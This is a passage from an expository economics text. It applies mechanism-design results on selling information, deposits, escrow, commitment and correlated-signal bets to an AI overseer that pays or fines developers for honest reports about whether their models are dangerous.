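and the left side must also be at least zero, the payoff from staying out. Only the payments are unknown, one for each combination of type and test result. The later beliefs that complicate the seller's program drop out, because the developer has no decision of its own to make with the overseer's signal. If no payments satisfy the conditions, then no protocol of any length achieves the decisions that the overseer wants.

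### Without a test, or without the power to fine

An overseer with no test of its own, or with one whose results are unrelated to the developer's type, can replace the payments after each report with their average, and then no longer needs the power to hold the developer to the deal. Let x(θ′) be the probability of a restriction after report θ′ and P(θ′) the average payment. The overseer can pay P(θ′)/x(θ′) when it imposes a restriction and nothing when it does not. If the report never leads to a restriction, it pays P(θ′). An honest developer was willing to join, so P(θ) is at least c_θ x(θ), and every restriction it faces comes with a payment that covers the cost. It therefore would not give up the payment to escape the restriction. A developer that lied might want to withdraw, but it would then get nothing, and it would have got at least that much by reporting honestly. This result is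 the overseer's counterpart to the theorem on independent signals.

This result is little help in the unfavourable case, where the restriction hurts the developer of a dangerous model more than the developer of a safe one. In that case, one round is as good as many only because neither works without a test.

The 1/n loss does not apply to an overseer that has no test and wants a definite yes or no for each type. If two reports led to the same decision but different payments, every developer that wanted that decision would make the better-paid report. All reports with the same decision must therefore bring the same payment, so a flat price costs no more than any menu. The information seller gains from a menu because she can sell some buyers a less precise version of the secret at a lower price. An overseer that insists on a full restriction has no such option, but if it would accept partial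 restrictions, a menu could save it money.

Of the assumptions that let one final payment replace the longer protocol, the power to collect fines is probably the hardest to meet when the overseer has a test. In the example with the opening statement, a developer whose model has just failed owes $5 million and has nothing to gain by staying. The longer protocol at least gave the developer $1 million at the start that it might have to hand back. In the one-payment version, the overseer holds none of the developer's money when the fine is due, so it needs either a court that will enforce the debt or a deposit taken before the test.

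## Theorems: when several rounds or deposits do better

Babaioff and colleagues prove (Theorem 5.2) that a two-round protocol can earn a seller of information strictly more than any one-round protocol when the buyer may leave at any time, the buyer's type is correlated with the secret, and the seller may never pay the buyer anything, not even a refund. The one-round theorems do not cover this case.

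### A secret sold in two steps

In effect, their example has a secret that is 0 or 1 and a buyer who must decide whether to launch a venture. If he launches, he earns 1 when the secret is 0 and loses 8 when it is 1. If he holds back, he earns 0 when the secret is 0 and 1 when it is 1. There are two equally likely types of buyer. The high type believes, correctly given what he knows, that the secret is 1 with probability 0.4, and the low type puts that probability at 0.6. Without the secret, both hold back because they could lose 8 by launching, so the high type earns 0.4 on average and the low type earns 0.6. A buyer who knows the secret always earns 1, so the secret is worth 0.6 to the high type and 0.4 to the low type.

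In a one-round scheme without refunds, the buyer has to pay before he learns anything, because he wouldn't pay afterward. At a price of 0.4, both types buy and the seller earns 0.4. At 0.6, only the high type buys and she earns 0.3 on average. Selling the low type a weaker version doesn't raise her revenue above 0.4. Suppose this version reveals a 0 only with probability a. It is worth 0.4a to the low type, and she charges that amount. It is worth 0.6a to the high type, so he could gain 0.2a by buying it. To keep him from doing so, she can charge him at most 0.6 − 0.2a for the full secret. At that price her average revenue is 0.3 + 0.1a, which reaches its maximum of 0.4 at a = 1, when the low type also gets the full secret.

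The better protocol gives the buyer a choice between a flat offer and a two-step offer:

- Under the flat offer, he pays 0.533 and learns the secret.
- Under the two-step offer, he pays nothing at first. If the secret is 0, the seller asks him for 0.8. If the secret is 1, she asks him for 0.8 with probability 1/6, and otherwise tells him at once, for free, that it is 1. If she asks and he pays, he learns the secret.

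The two types see the two-step offer differently:

| | High type | Low type |
|---|---|---|
| Initial belief that the secret is 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Probability that the seller asks for 0.8 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Belief that the secret is 1 once she has asked | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Worth of learning the secret at that point | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Average cost of the two-step offer | 0.5333 | 0.4 |

The seller asks the low type for the second payment with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5. The probability that she asks and the secret is 1 is only 0.1, so when she asks, his belief that it is 1 falls to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. He would then earn 0.2 by holding back and 1 if he knew the secret, so he is just willing to pay 0.8. The two-step offer therefore costs him 0.4 on average, which is all the secret is worth to him, so he would not pay the flat price of 0.533. The high type would also pay 0.8 if asked, but he expects her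 to ask more often. The two-step offer would cost him 0.5333 on average, so he takes the flat offer at 0.533. The seller earns 0.5 × 0.533 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4665.

A buyer would gain nothing by taking the free disclosure and leaving, although the disclosure changes how much the remaining information is worth. If the seller tells him that the secret is 1, he holds back, as he would have done anyway. If she asks for 0.8 and he leaves without paying, he still can't do better than hold back, and the high type is exactly indifferent between launching and holding back.

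The seller profits because the two types disagree about how often she will send a bill. She could exploit this more directly by sending a bill of 1 when the secret is 0 and no bill when it is 1. A committed high type would pay 0.6 on average and a committed low type 0.4, so she would collect the full value, 0.5. But a buyer who can leave would learn the secret from that bill without having to pay it. The request for 0.8 reveals only part of the secret and leaves the buyer unsure enough to pay to learn the rest.

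The seller can earn more than 0.4665. If she asks with probability 0.15 instead of 1/6 when the secret is 1, and changes the two prices to 0.816 and 0.538, the same calculation gives about 0.469. Babaioff and colleagues prove (Theorem 5.4) that without refunds she cannot get arbitrarily close to 0.5 from a buyer who can leave. They left open the problem of characterising the best protocols for this setting, and asked in particular for an algorithm that decides whether a given revenue is attainable. The problem still appears to be unsolved. Chen and colleagues work in the same setting but avoid the problem by allowing refunds.

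In *Information Selling under Prior Disagreement*, Rivera Mora and Rodriguez (2025) point to another case in which two steps separate the types of buyer better than one. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin found this case, which involves three types, in 2018.

### What a deposit does

A deposit solves the seller's problem but requires a second transfer. In the example, she takes 1 from the buyer before revealing the secret, then keeps the money if the secret is 0 and returns it if the secret is 1. The high type expects to pay 0.6 and the low type 0.4, so both are willing to join, and she earns the full 0.5. Once the buyer knows the secret, he owes nothing more, so he has no reason to leave. In general, the deposit has to cover the most the buyer could owe, and the seller can combine the refund with the final settlement.

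Babaioff and colleagues see two practical drawbacks. The buyer has to raise a large sum even when he will end up paying little, and the effort of setting up any payment at all may put some buyers off. The sums can also become enormous when the buyer's type is only weakly related to the secret.

The developer that collects $3 million if its model passes the overseer's test and owes $5 million if the model fails could instead deposit $5 million before the test. It would get back $8 million after a pass and nothing after a failure. The net payments are the same, apart from the interest on the deposit, and a developer whose model has failed can't save anything by leaving. But the overseer may now be tempted to walk away after a pass, when it holds $5 million of the developer's money and owes $8 million. An escrow agent could remove both temptations by holding the developer's $5 million and the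 overseer's $3 million and paying out according to the test result, provided that the agent can trust whoever reports the result.

Some developers may be unable or unwilling to pay the overseer anything. With them, the overseer gains nothing by paying in instalments, although Theorem 5.2 might suggest that it would. The argument for this is not in Babaioff and colleagues' paper. Assume that the overseer keeps its promises and that only the overseer makes payments. The developer can leave at any point, which frees it from any restriction not yet in force, and it uses the overseer's test results only to decide whether to leave. Now suppose the overseer holds back every instalment until the end. An honest developer that would have stayed after receiving the earlier instalments has even more reason to stay, because leaving would now mean losing them. A dishonest developer that planned to collect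 a few instalments and quit would receive none. Honest developers still receive the same total and lying is no more attractive than before, so one payment at the end works as well as the whole series.

In the seller's problem, the party with the private type owes the money, and extra rounds get that party to pay. When the overseer pays, the developer stays to collect the money it has not yet received. Theorem 5.2 applies directly to an overseer only if the overseer has information to sell, such as the results of a test that uses classified knowledge.

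### When the developer's means are also secret

Chen and colleagues use the locked box, with two equally likely keys, to show why a single transfer can fall short when only the buyer knows his budget, even if signals are independent. The object inside is now worth 120 to one type of buyer and 80 to another, so knowing the right key is worth 60 to the first and 40 to the second. The first has only 50 to spend, while the second has 100. The seller knows neither the buyer's value nor his budget.

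The best scheme with a single transfer charges everyone 40 and earns 40. At 50, only the first buyer would buy, for an average of 25. Chen and colleagues let the buyer choose between two ways to pay:

- He pays 50 and learns the right key.
- He pays 100, gets 61 back and learns the right key.

The buyer with 50 can't put down the 100 deposit that the second way requires, so he pays 50. The other buyer can, and pays 39 net. The seller earns 44.5 on average. No scheme could average more than 45, because one buyer has only 50 and the other will pay at most 40.

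The only purpose of this deposit is to show that the buyer has the money, not to stop him from leaving early. The seller returns part of it before she reveals anything. Chen and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.5) that with independent signals and a private budget, some scheme of this kind is always optimal. In such a scheme, the buyer reports his type, deposits his whole budget, gets part of it back and receives a recommendation.

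With correlated signals, the buyer again deposits his whole budget in the optimal scheme (Theorem 4.2). He then receives a recommendation and either loses the deposit or gets it back together with all the money that the seller has set aside for the scheme. No refund in between is necessary, because a buyer who cares only about averages does not mind if the seller replaces an intermediate refund with a lottery between the two extremes. Once only two refunds remain, the seller can merge all the signals that carry the same recommendation and the same refund. An honest buyer loses nothing by this, because he would have taken the same action after each of them, but a dishonest buyer may lose information that he could have used.

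An overseer faces the same difficulty when it doesn't know how large a fine a developer could pay. A start-up with rich backers may claim to be poor. A developer can prove that it has money by depositing it, but it can't prove in the same way that it has none, so the overseer has to make the large deposit attractive, as the refund of 61 does. The all-or-nothing refund is less promising, because few companies would stake all their available funds on one test, and few public bodies could justify to an auditor paying out everything they had.

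### When neither side can make binding promises

The results so far assume that the designer of the scheme keeps its word. Without that assumption, the holder of information faces a problem that Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. As Bergemann and Ottaviani (2022) explain in *Information markets and nonmarkets*, buyers may be sure of the information's value only after they have seen it, and by then they can take it without paying. A developer that shows its test records to an overseer faces the same risk.

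*Selling Information* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) studies a firm that is thinking of hiring an agent for a project. The agent knows whether she is competent and can prove it if she is, but once she has done so the firm has no reason to pay for the proof. Hörner and Skrzypacz show that she can do best by giving away part of the evidence and then selling the rest bit by bit. She still gets only part of what the information is worth, but with a third party's help she can get the maximum.

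A small example, not theirs, illustrates this. The firm gains 100 if it hires a competent agent, loses 100 if it hires an incompetent one, and gets 0 if it hires nobody. One agent in four is competent. The agent cares only about what the firm pays her for evidence. She can take tests that a competent agent always passes and an incompetent one passes only sometimes. The firm decides before each test whether to pay, and she stops if it refuses.

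Suppose first that she offers complete proof in a single step. The firm would not hire her without it, and with it gains 100 in one case out of four, so it will pay up to 25. Now suppose she starts with a free test that an incompetent agent passes one time in three. If she passes, the firm's belief that she is competent rises to

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.75\times\tfrac13}=0.5.$$

At that belief, the firm only breaks even by hiring her, so the free test alone gains it nothing. But complete proof is now worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to the firm. A competent agent knows she will pass the free test, so the test doubles her income from 25 to 50.

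She can also split what remains. A second test of the same kind would raise the belief from 0.5 to 0.75. The firm expects a pass with probability 2/3, after which hiring her would be worth 50 on average, so it pays 33.3 for the test. Complete proof is then worth another 25, for a total of 58.3. In general, once the belief p is at least one half, a test that would raise it to p′ is worth

$$100\left(1-\frac{p}{p'}\right)$$

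to the firm. If the agent divides the way from 0.5 to 1 into n steps that each raise the belief by the same factor, a competent agent earns 100n(1 − 2^(−1/n)). This comes to about 67 with ten steps, and it approaches 100 ln 2, about 69.3, as the steps become very small. It never reaches 100.

The agent could get the full 100 by using an escrow agent. The firm deposits 100 with the escrow agent, and the agent shows her evidence only to the escrow agent. If the evidence is good, the escrow agent advises the firm to hire her and gives her the money. Otherwise, the escrow agent returns the money to the firm. The firm gains 100 from a competent agent and pays 100 for her, so it breaks even. At a price of 99, it would gain 1.

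The firm's expected payment is 25 in every version, but who receives the money differs. In the single-step sale, the firm pays before it sees anything, so incompetent agents also receive 25. In the gradual sale, most of them drop out after a test or two, and under escrow they receive nothing. This agrees with Rivera Mora and Rodriguez, who say that in Hörner and Skrzypacz's model, a seller who did not yet know her own type would be indifferent between a gradual sale and an immediate one.

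For an overseer, the "agent" might be a developer that claims to have a reliable way to remove a dangerous capability and doesn't mind whether other companies have to adopt it. The overseer is then the party likely to walk away. Paying by instalments or through escrow would not save the overseer money on average, but more of the money would go to developers that really have the evidence, which matters if the overseer wants them to keep producing it.

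*Reselling Information* (2020) describes another remedy for the same problem, from Anton and Yao (1994), in which the seller commits to sell her idea to the buyer's competitors if he takes it without paying. An overseer usually has no competitors, so this threat usually wouldn't work. The paper itself focuses on a different problem, which is that buyers may resell what they have bought and so drive resale prices towards zero. A developer hoping to sell the same test results to several countries' safety institutes would face this risk if the institutes shared them.

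### Instalments for bare claims, and for buyers who disagree

Hörner and Skrzypacz's agent has proof. Instalments can also work for bare claims, as Sadakane (2023), in *Multistage information transmission with voluntary monetary transfers*, shows. An expert knows a number θ between 0 and 1, and a decision-maker has to choose a number y. She wants y to equal θ, while he wants it to equal θ + b, where b measures his bias. If y is how widely a model may be used and θ is the widest use that is safe, the expert is a developer that always wants a little more than is safe. The payoffs are

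$$-(y-\theta)^2-\sum_t w_t \quad\text{for the decision-maker,}\qquad -s(y-\theta-b)^2+\sum_t w_t \quad\text{for the expert,}$$

where w_t is what she pays him after his message in period t and s is the weight he puts on the decision. No contract binds her to pay anything.

The expert is tempted to exaggerate, so she pays him for messages that lead her to choose a lower y. With many periods, he begins by saying whether θ lies in one of a few broad ranges at the top. If it does, he says which one, and the talk and the payments end. If it does not, he reports step by step that θ is lower still, and she pays him each time. If she ever fails to pay, all his later messages are meaningless. She makes her last payment because he still hasn't told her which of several ranges at the bottom θ falls in. Sadakane calls this withheld information "the last hostage".

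The information that the expert holds back until the decision-maker pays has to be something the expert would tell her truthfully for nothing, since no payment follows it. The scheme therefore works only if the expert's bias is small enough to allow some honest communication without payment. The decision-maker never learns everything, but she can learn nearly everything in the middle of the range. Sadakane finds that she can do better than with a mediator and no payments if the bias is small, or if she cares more about the decision and the expert cares more about money. An overseer with no legal power to sign such contracts could still pay for admissions in this way, as long as the developer always had something left to tell.

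More rounds can also hurt the party that pays. Rivera Mora and Rodriguez study a buyer and a seller who openly disagree about the odds. In their example, a manager must decide whether to update a firewall, and the right decision earns him 1. He is 90 per cent sure he knows whether his data are vulnerable or safe, so complete information is worth only 0.1 to him. The seller thinks the two states are equally likely. She first offers a free test that always gives a warning if his belief is wrong and gives one time in nine if it is right. After a warning, he considers both states equally likely and will pay 0.5 for the truth. She thinks a warning has probability 5/9, so she expects to earn 5/18, or about 0.28, compared with 0.1 from selling complete information at the start.

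The manager thinks the warning will come only one time in five, so he expects to pay 0.1 on average and sees no harm in the free test. If the seller is right about the odds, he will pay nearly three times as much on average. Rivera Mora and Rodriguez show that the seller gains from a gradual sale if and only if the two disagree, although her expected revenue stays bounded however many rounds she adds. They also show that a regulator who wanted to protect such buyers might ban free samples. An overseer that is much more confident than the developer about what a model can do is in the manager's position, and may do better to insist on one price for the complete results.

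### When the overseer cannot promise restraint

In all these cases, the overseer was tempted to keep its money. It may also be tempted to use what it has learned against the developer. If a developer admits to a dangerous model in return for a payment of 4 and a mild restriction, the overseer is then certain of the danger and may prefer a harsher response.

Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, gives a condition under which a designer who cannot make promises does as well as one who can. When the agent has finitely many strategies, it is sufficient that the designer's best attainable payoff does not jump when the rules change slightly from the optimal ones. The example with restriction costs of 4 and 10 fails this condition, because every developer with a dangerous model confesses at a payment of 4 and none does at 3.99. Hancart also constructs a case with documents in which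 promises do matter. Only one type of agent has a certain incriminating document, and the designer would like to promise moderate treatment to anyone who shows it. But once an agent shows it, the designer prefers the harshest treatment. Agents foresee this and withhold the document, so the designer treats everyone alike.

Economists have found two ways to describe what can still be achieved. Bester and Strausz showed in 2001 that the designer can still ask for the agent's type, but the agent may have to lie some of the time so that an admission does not reveal too much. In *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, Doval and Skreta (2018) have the mechanism, rather than the agent, obscure the information. The agent reports her type privately and truthfully. The mechanism then announces an outcome and a *belief*, a set of probabilities for the possible types, and the designer learns nothing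 else. They prove that mechanisms of this form can reproduce every equilibrium of every other mechanism, even over many periods, when the designer can bind itself only one period at a time. The usual conditions on honesty and participation still apply. The announced beliefs must also average out to the initial one, and the designer's later actions must be its best choices given the belief it holds.

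In an example of the favourable case, a model is dangerous with probability 0.3, and restricting it costs the developer 4 if it is dangerous and 10 if it is safe. The overseer will restrict a model that it thinks is more likely dangerous than not. If it is more than 60 per cent sure that the model is dangerous, it will close the whole project without compensation, whatever it promised earlier. A developer with a dangerous model will therefore not admit the danger in return for a payment of 4.

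Suppose an independent body takes the report instead. If the developer says "dangerous", the body always tells the overseer to restrict the model. If the developer says "safe", the body still tells the overseer to restrict it with probability 2/7. The overseer therefore hears "restrict" with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.5. When it does, it believes the model is dangerous with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, which is just low enough that it goes no further than a restriction. In the other half of cases, the overseer knows the model is safe.

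The body pays the developer 5.71 with a restriction and 1.71 without one, from money the overseer handed over in advance. A developer with a dangerous model ends up with 1.71 either way, so it has no reason to lie. A developer with a safe model that reports honestly loses 4.29 with probability 2/7 and gains 1.71 with probability 5/7. It breaks even on average, so it is just willing to take part if it cannot back out afterwards. If it falsely reported a dangerous model, it would lose 4.29 for certain. Because the overseer cannot bind itself, restricting every dangerous model takes an expected payment of 3.71 instead of 1.2, and two in seven safe models face a restriction that nobody wanted.

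The problem grows when the two sides expect to meet again. Suppose the overseer already knows that a developer's next three models will be dangerous and wants to restrict each of them, but does not know whether each restriction costs the developer 4 or 10. If the developer accepts a low price for the first model, the overseer learns that the cost is 4 and will pay no more than that for the other two. If a developer with a cost of 4 refuses, it can pass for one with a cost of 10 and earn 6 on each of the later models. It will therefore reveal its cost only for a first payment of at least 16, which covers the cost of 4 and the 12 it could have earned later. But a developer with a cost of 10 would also accept 16, gain 6, and refuse the low offers that follow. No first price is therefore acceptable to the low-cost developer alone. An overseer that could fix the terms for all three models in advance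 would avoid this problem.

*Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* (2014) illustrates how much commitment can be worth when a seller makes n sales to the same buyer, whose value for the good is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. She can earn n/4 with commitment, but without it her total revenue does not grow with n in the equilibria the paper examines.

A designer has more reason to keep its promises when it deals with several agents. In *Turning the Ratchet* (2024), the agents reveal their types at different times and talk to one another, so if the designer mistreats one, the others find out. The designer also spreads the reward for an honest low-cost agent over several periods, so that a high-cost agent can't pose as low-cost, collect the whole reward and quit. An overseer that licenses several developers and will need honest reports from each for years may be able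 to keep its promises without an escrow agent.

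## Theorems: payments that depend on the overseer's own tests

In the unfavourable case, a restriction costs the developer $10 million if its model is dangerous and $4 million if it is safe. No scheme that relies only on the developer's word can then restrict dangerous models more often than safe ones. A test of the model makes this possible, even if the test is inaccurate, because developers of dangerous and safe models expect different results. The overseer can attach a payment to each result, so that the same schedule of payments is worth more on average to one developer than to the other.

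A dangerous model tests positive with probability q and a safe one with probability 1 − q, so the test is right with probability q for either kind. The developer knows q, cannot tamper with the test, and makes its report before the overseer runs it. As before, three models in ten are dangerous, a developer that stays out gets no money and faces no restriction, and all sums are in millions of dollars.

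### A payment for confirmed admissions

Suppose q is 0.8. The overseer restricts every developer that admits to a dangerous model and pays it 12.5 if the test then comes back positive. The overseer pays nothing in any other case.

If a developer has a dangerous model and says so, its expected payment is 0.8 × 12.5 = 10, which just covers its loss. If a developer has a safe model but falsely confesses, its expected payment is 0.2 × 12.5 = 2.5, less than the 4 it would lose. Both therefore report honestly. The overseer's expected cost is 0.3 × 10 = 3. This is the minimum, because a developer with a dangerous model would decline to take part if its expected payment were any lower.

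If the overseer relied on the test alone, it would miss one dangerous model in five and restrict one safe model in five. With the report, it makes no mistakes. It restricts a model whose developer admits the danger, even if the test comes back negative, and uses the test result only to set the payment.

We can split the payment into a fixed 10 and a side bet on the test, in which the developer wins 2.5 after a positive result and loses 10 after a negative one. A developer with a dangerous model breaks even on the bet on average, since 0.8 × 2.5 = 0.2 × 10. A developer with a safe model would lose an average of 7.5 on the bet. A false confession would gain that developer 10 − 4 = 6 without the bet, so adding the bet turns the gain into an average loss of 1.5.

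The overseer would save 12.5 by hiding a positive result, so someone else must be able to check the result. Danau and Vinella (2016), in *On the optimal use of correlated information in contractual design*, assume that everyone sees the signal and that a court can enforce a contract based on it. One of their examples is the outcome of an audit.

### Which types a bet can separate

Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, worked out when such bets are possible. They studied auctions in which bidders know something about one another that the seller does not. The seller can use each bidder's report to set the terms of a bet for the others, and under the right condition she earns as much on average as if she knew what each bidder was willing to pay.

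The condition concerns beliefs. Let π_t be the list of probabilities that type t assigns to the possible test results. The types satisfy *convex independence* if no type's list is a weighted average of the other types' lists:

$$\pi_t \;\neq\; \sum_{s\neq t}\mu_s\,\pi_s \quad\text{for all weights } \mu_s\ge 0 \text{ that sum to } 1.$$

*Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon, 2018) gives the standard argument. If π_t lies outside the set of averages of the others, a flat surface can separate it from them. This means that some bet z_t has zero expected value for type t and negative expected value for every other type. The designer offers type t the fixed sum it would get if its type were known, plus α times the bet. The size of α doesn't change type t's expected payment, but a large enough α makes every other type expect to lose more on the bet than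 it could gain by claiming to be type t. The designer repeats this for every type and offers the resulting menu.

Suppose a test with two possible results comes back positive with probability 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, depending on the type of model. The middle type's beliefs are the average of the other two types' beliefs, so convex independence fails. Any bet that is fair to the middle type is profitable for the 0.8 type if it pays off after a positive result, and for the 0.2 type if it pays off after a negative result.

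Even then the overseer may not need to pay a rent. Danau and Vinella describe a result by Riordan and Sappington (1988) showing that, with fewer signals than types, this depends on how costs rise from type to type. Suppose the restriction costs the three types 4, 6 and 10, and the overseer wants to restrict all of them and pay each only its cost. It can offer the middle type 11 after a positive result and 1 after a negative one, which is worth 6 on average. The same offer is worth only 3 to the low type and 9 to the high type, so neither wants it. If the middle cost is 8 instead of 6, every schedule worth 8 to the middle type is worth more than 4 to the low type or more than 10 to the high type, so at least one of them will claim to be the middle type.

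If a test has at least as many possible results as there are types, almost every set of beliefs satisfies convex independence. So in theory, private knowledge should hardly ever earn its owner anything. Lopomo and colleagues call this a puzzle because it seems unrealistic.

McAfee and Reny (1992), in *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design*, extended the result to infinitely many types, which is the relevant case if danger is a matter of degree. Under the corresponding condition on beliefs, the designer can use a finite menu to keep every type's rent below any positive amount ε. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2019), in *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction*, show by example that she cannot always reduce every type's rent to zero, even with an infinite menu. Some types in their example satisfy McAfee and Reny's condition, but no bet is both fair to them and a losing one for every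 other type.

### One contract for everyone

Babaioff and colleagues adapted Cremer and McLean's idea to the sale of information to a committed buyer. Put the joint probabilities μ(ω, θ) of the seller's signal and the buyer's type in a matrix, with one column for each type. Their Theorem 4.2 states that if the rank of this matrix equals the number of types, the seller can collect the full value of the secret from every type with a single contract. She reveals ω and charges t(ω), where the charges solve

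$$\sum_{\omega} t(\omega)\,\mu(\omega,\theta)=\mu(\theta)\,\xi(\theta)\quad\text{for every type }\theta .$$

The rank condition guarantees a solution. It is stricter than convex independence because it rules out combinations with negative weights as well as averages, but it lets the seller set the same charges for everyone instead of offering a menu. Each type then expects to pay exactly what the secret is worth to it.

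In the locked-box example with beliefs of 0.4 and 0.6 about key 0, where the secret is worth 1.2 and 2, the charges have to satisfy

$$0.4\,t(0)+0.6\,t(1)=1.2,\qquad 0.6\,t(0)+0.4\,t(1)=2,$$

so t(0) = 3.6 and t(1) = −0.4. A buyer pays 3.6 if the right key is key 0 and receives 0.4 if it is key 1. The seller earns 1.6 on average, which is all that the secret is worth. When she charged 3 for key 0 and nothing for key 1, she earned 1.5. She gets the last 0.1 only because she is willing to pay the buyer in some cases.

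### Weak tests and large bets

A less accurate test requires a larger payment. If the overseer pays only for confirmed admissions, it must pay 10/q to cover the cost of the restriction. A false admission then earns a developer with a safe model 10(1 − q)/q on average, which is at most 4 as long as q is at least 5/7, or about 0.714. At exactly 5/7, the payment is 14.

Below 5/7, the overseer also has to fine a developer whose admission the test does not confirm. Let a be the payment after a positive result and b the payment after a negative one. At q = 0.55, an expected cost of 3 requires

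$$0.55\,a+0.45\,b=10,\qquad 0.45\,a+0.55\,b\le 4.$$

The smallest bet that satisfies both has a = 37 and b = −23, meaning a payment of 37 and a fine of 23. A positive result from this test raises the probability of danger only from 0.30 to 0.34, so the test is nearly useless as a guide to action. The bet still makes every developer report honestly, at the same expected cost as with a test that is right four times in five.

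For q below 5/7, the payment is 3/(2q − 1) + 7 and the fine is 3/(2q − 1) − 7. The table also gives the lowest expected cost for an overseer that cannot impose fines.

| Accuracy q | Payment for a confirmed admission | Fine for an unconfirmed admission | Expected cost with fines | Expected cost without fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 12.5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5/7 | 14 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.65 | 17 | 3 | 3 | 4.68 |
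| 0.60 | 22 | 8 | 3 | 7.32 |
| 0.55 | 37 | 23 | 3 | 14.96 |
| 0.51 | 157 | 143 | 3 | 75.07 |

With unlimited fines, the expected cost stays at 3 for every q above one half, but at exactly one half no payments work. Babaioff and colleagues found the same kind of jump. When the buyer's type is independent of the key, the seller can do no better than charge 1.5. If the four joint probabilities move from 0.25 to 0.25001 and 0.24999, she can collect almost the full value of 2, but only with enormous payments in both directions. They print the two charges as −24,996 and 25,004. Those figures omit the factor μ(θ) = 1/2 in their own formula, and the correct charges are about −12,498 and 12,502. With either pair, the buyer would risk thousands on nearly even odds to learn something worth about 2.

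They also prove that if the seller may not pay the buyer and every combination of signal and type is possible, the jump disappears and her maximum revenue changes gradually with the probabilities. They find that a seller who has the probabilities slightly wrong can give up a small fraction of her revenue to design a contract that still works for all probabilities close enough to her estimate.

### When the overseer cannot impose the fine

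The cheapest scheme without fines at q = 0.55 pays 37 for a confirmed admission and 23 for a confirmed report of safety. It is the scheme with fines plus a bonus of 23, paid to every developer whose test comes back negative, whatever the developer reported. The bonus cancels the fine and does not affect which report a developer chooses, because it is the same for both. A negative result has probability 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.52, so the bonus costs 11.96 on average and brings the total to 14.96. A flat price of 10 would restrict every model for 10, so the overseer pays about 5 more to leave the safe ones unrestricted.

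Even a modest power to fine, up to 10, lets the overseer cut its expected cost from 14.96 to 4.96. It can reduce all four payments by 10, to 27 and 13 for confirmed reports and −10 for unconfirmed ones. This doesn't change how much a developer expects to gain or lose by lying instead of telling the truth, and every developer is still willing to take part. The overseer could secure the fine by taking a deposit before the test.

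Demougin and Garvie (1991), in *Contractual Design with Correlated Information under Limited Liability*, found this threshold pattern in a more general model. If payments to the agent cannot be negative, this limit matters only if the signal responds too weakly to the agent's type. The agent then earns a rent, and the principal has to accept a less efficient outcome, though a better one than without a signal. If the signal responds strongly enough, the agent earns no rent from its private information.

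They also consider a stricter limit, under which the agent must never end up with a loss. The overseer's first scheme violates this limit. At q = 0.8, an honest developer with a dangerous model gets a negative test result one time in five. It then receives nothing for bearing a restriction that costs 10, and would abandon the agreement if it could. The overseer therefore has to pay at least 10 for every admission. This makes false confessions attractive, so it also has to reward honest reports of safety. The cheapest payments are 12 for a confirmed admission, 10 for an unconfirmed one and 8 for a confirmed report of safety. They cost 7.96 on average, compared with 3 under the first scheme. *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (2026) notes that in auctions, too, full extraction is impossible in general if no bidder may end up with a loss after the fact.

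With more than two types, it also matters how the bet's payments vary across signals. Danau and Vinella study an agent that can lose at most L. According to their survey, Gary-Bobo and Spiegel (2006) showed that rewarding one signal and punishing all others equally keeps the largest punishment as small as possible. Danau and Vinella find that this bet may deter small misstatements but not large ones, because the types on both sides of an intermediate type can prefer its contract to their own. Their remedy is a third, intermediate payment for the signal least typical of high types. If L is still too small to deter every lie, the principal changes what it asks the agent to do. For an overseer, this could mean accepting milder restrictions for some types of model.

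### Developers that dislike risk

The calculations so far assume that the developer cares only about averages. Amarante (2003), in *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions*, credits Robert (1991) with showing that full extraction fails if the agents are risk-averse or have limited liability.

Suppose a developer weighs losses twice as heavily as gains. At q = 0.55, an honest admission leaves it 27 ahead with probability 0.55 and 33 behind with probability 0.45. It values this at 14.85 − 2 × 14.85, a loss of 14.85, so it declines to take part. The overseer could persuade it to take part with a payment of 51.85 and a fine of 15.58, which would still deter a developer with a safe model and the same aversion to losses from making the same admission. The expected cost would rise from 3 to 6.45. A more accurate test reduces both the developer's risk and the extra payment needed to cover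 it, so the overseer's cost depends heavily on how accurate outside tests of AI models are.

### Developers whose costs or beliefs are unknown

A bet on a test can separate developers only if they expect different results. Suppose a restriction costs some developers of dangerous models 10 and others 6, and they all expect a positive result with the same probability. No bet can distinguish them, so an overseer that wants to restrict them all has to pay each 10 on average, and those with a cost of 6 keep a rent of 4.

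Differences in how much a restriction would cost developers of safe models are easier to handle. Under the original scheme at q = 0.8, those who would lose less than 2.5 from the restriction will falsely confess. The overseer can instead pay 13.33 for a confirmed admission and charge a fine of 3.33 for an unconfirmed one. Developers of dangerous models still expect to receive 10 on average. Developers of safe models would receive zero on average, so they don't benefit from a false confession, however little the restriction would cost them.

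Economists disagree about how common it is for people with the same beliefs to have different preferences. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, argue that Cremer and McLean's result depends on fixing the number of types in advance, and that full extraction is typically impossible in a broader family of models. Others, among them Chen and Xiong (2013), reached the opposite conclusion with a different definition of "typical". It is fairly clear that AI developers with the same beliefs will often have different preferences, because what a restriction would cost them depends on their customers, competitors and cash reserves, and a test of the model reveals little about these.

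The overseer may also misjudge what the developer expects from the test. Lopomo and colleagues (2018) suppose that the designer knows only a set of beliefs that each type might hold, and requires honesty to be best for every belief in the set. In their main example, a type's belief is a mixture with weight 1 − ε on the belief the designer has in mind and weight ε on any other belief. They prove that full extraction is still possible if ε is small but not if it is large.

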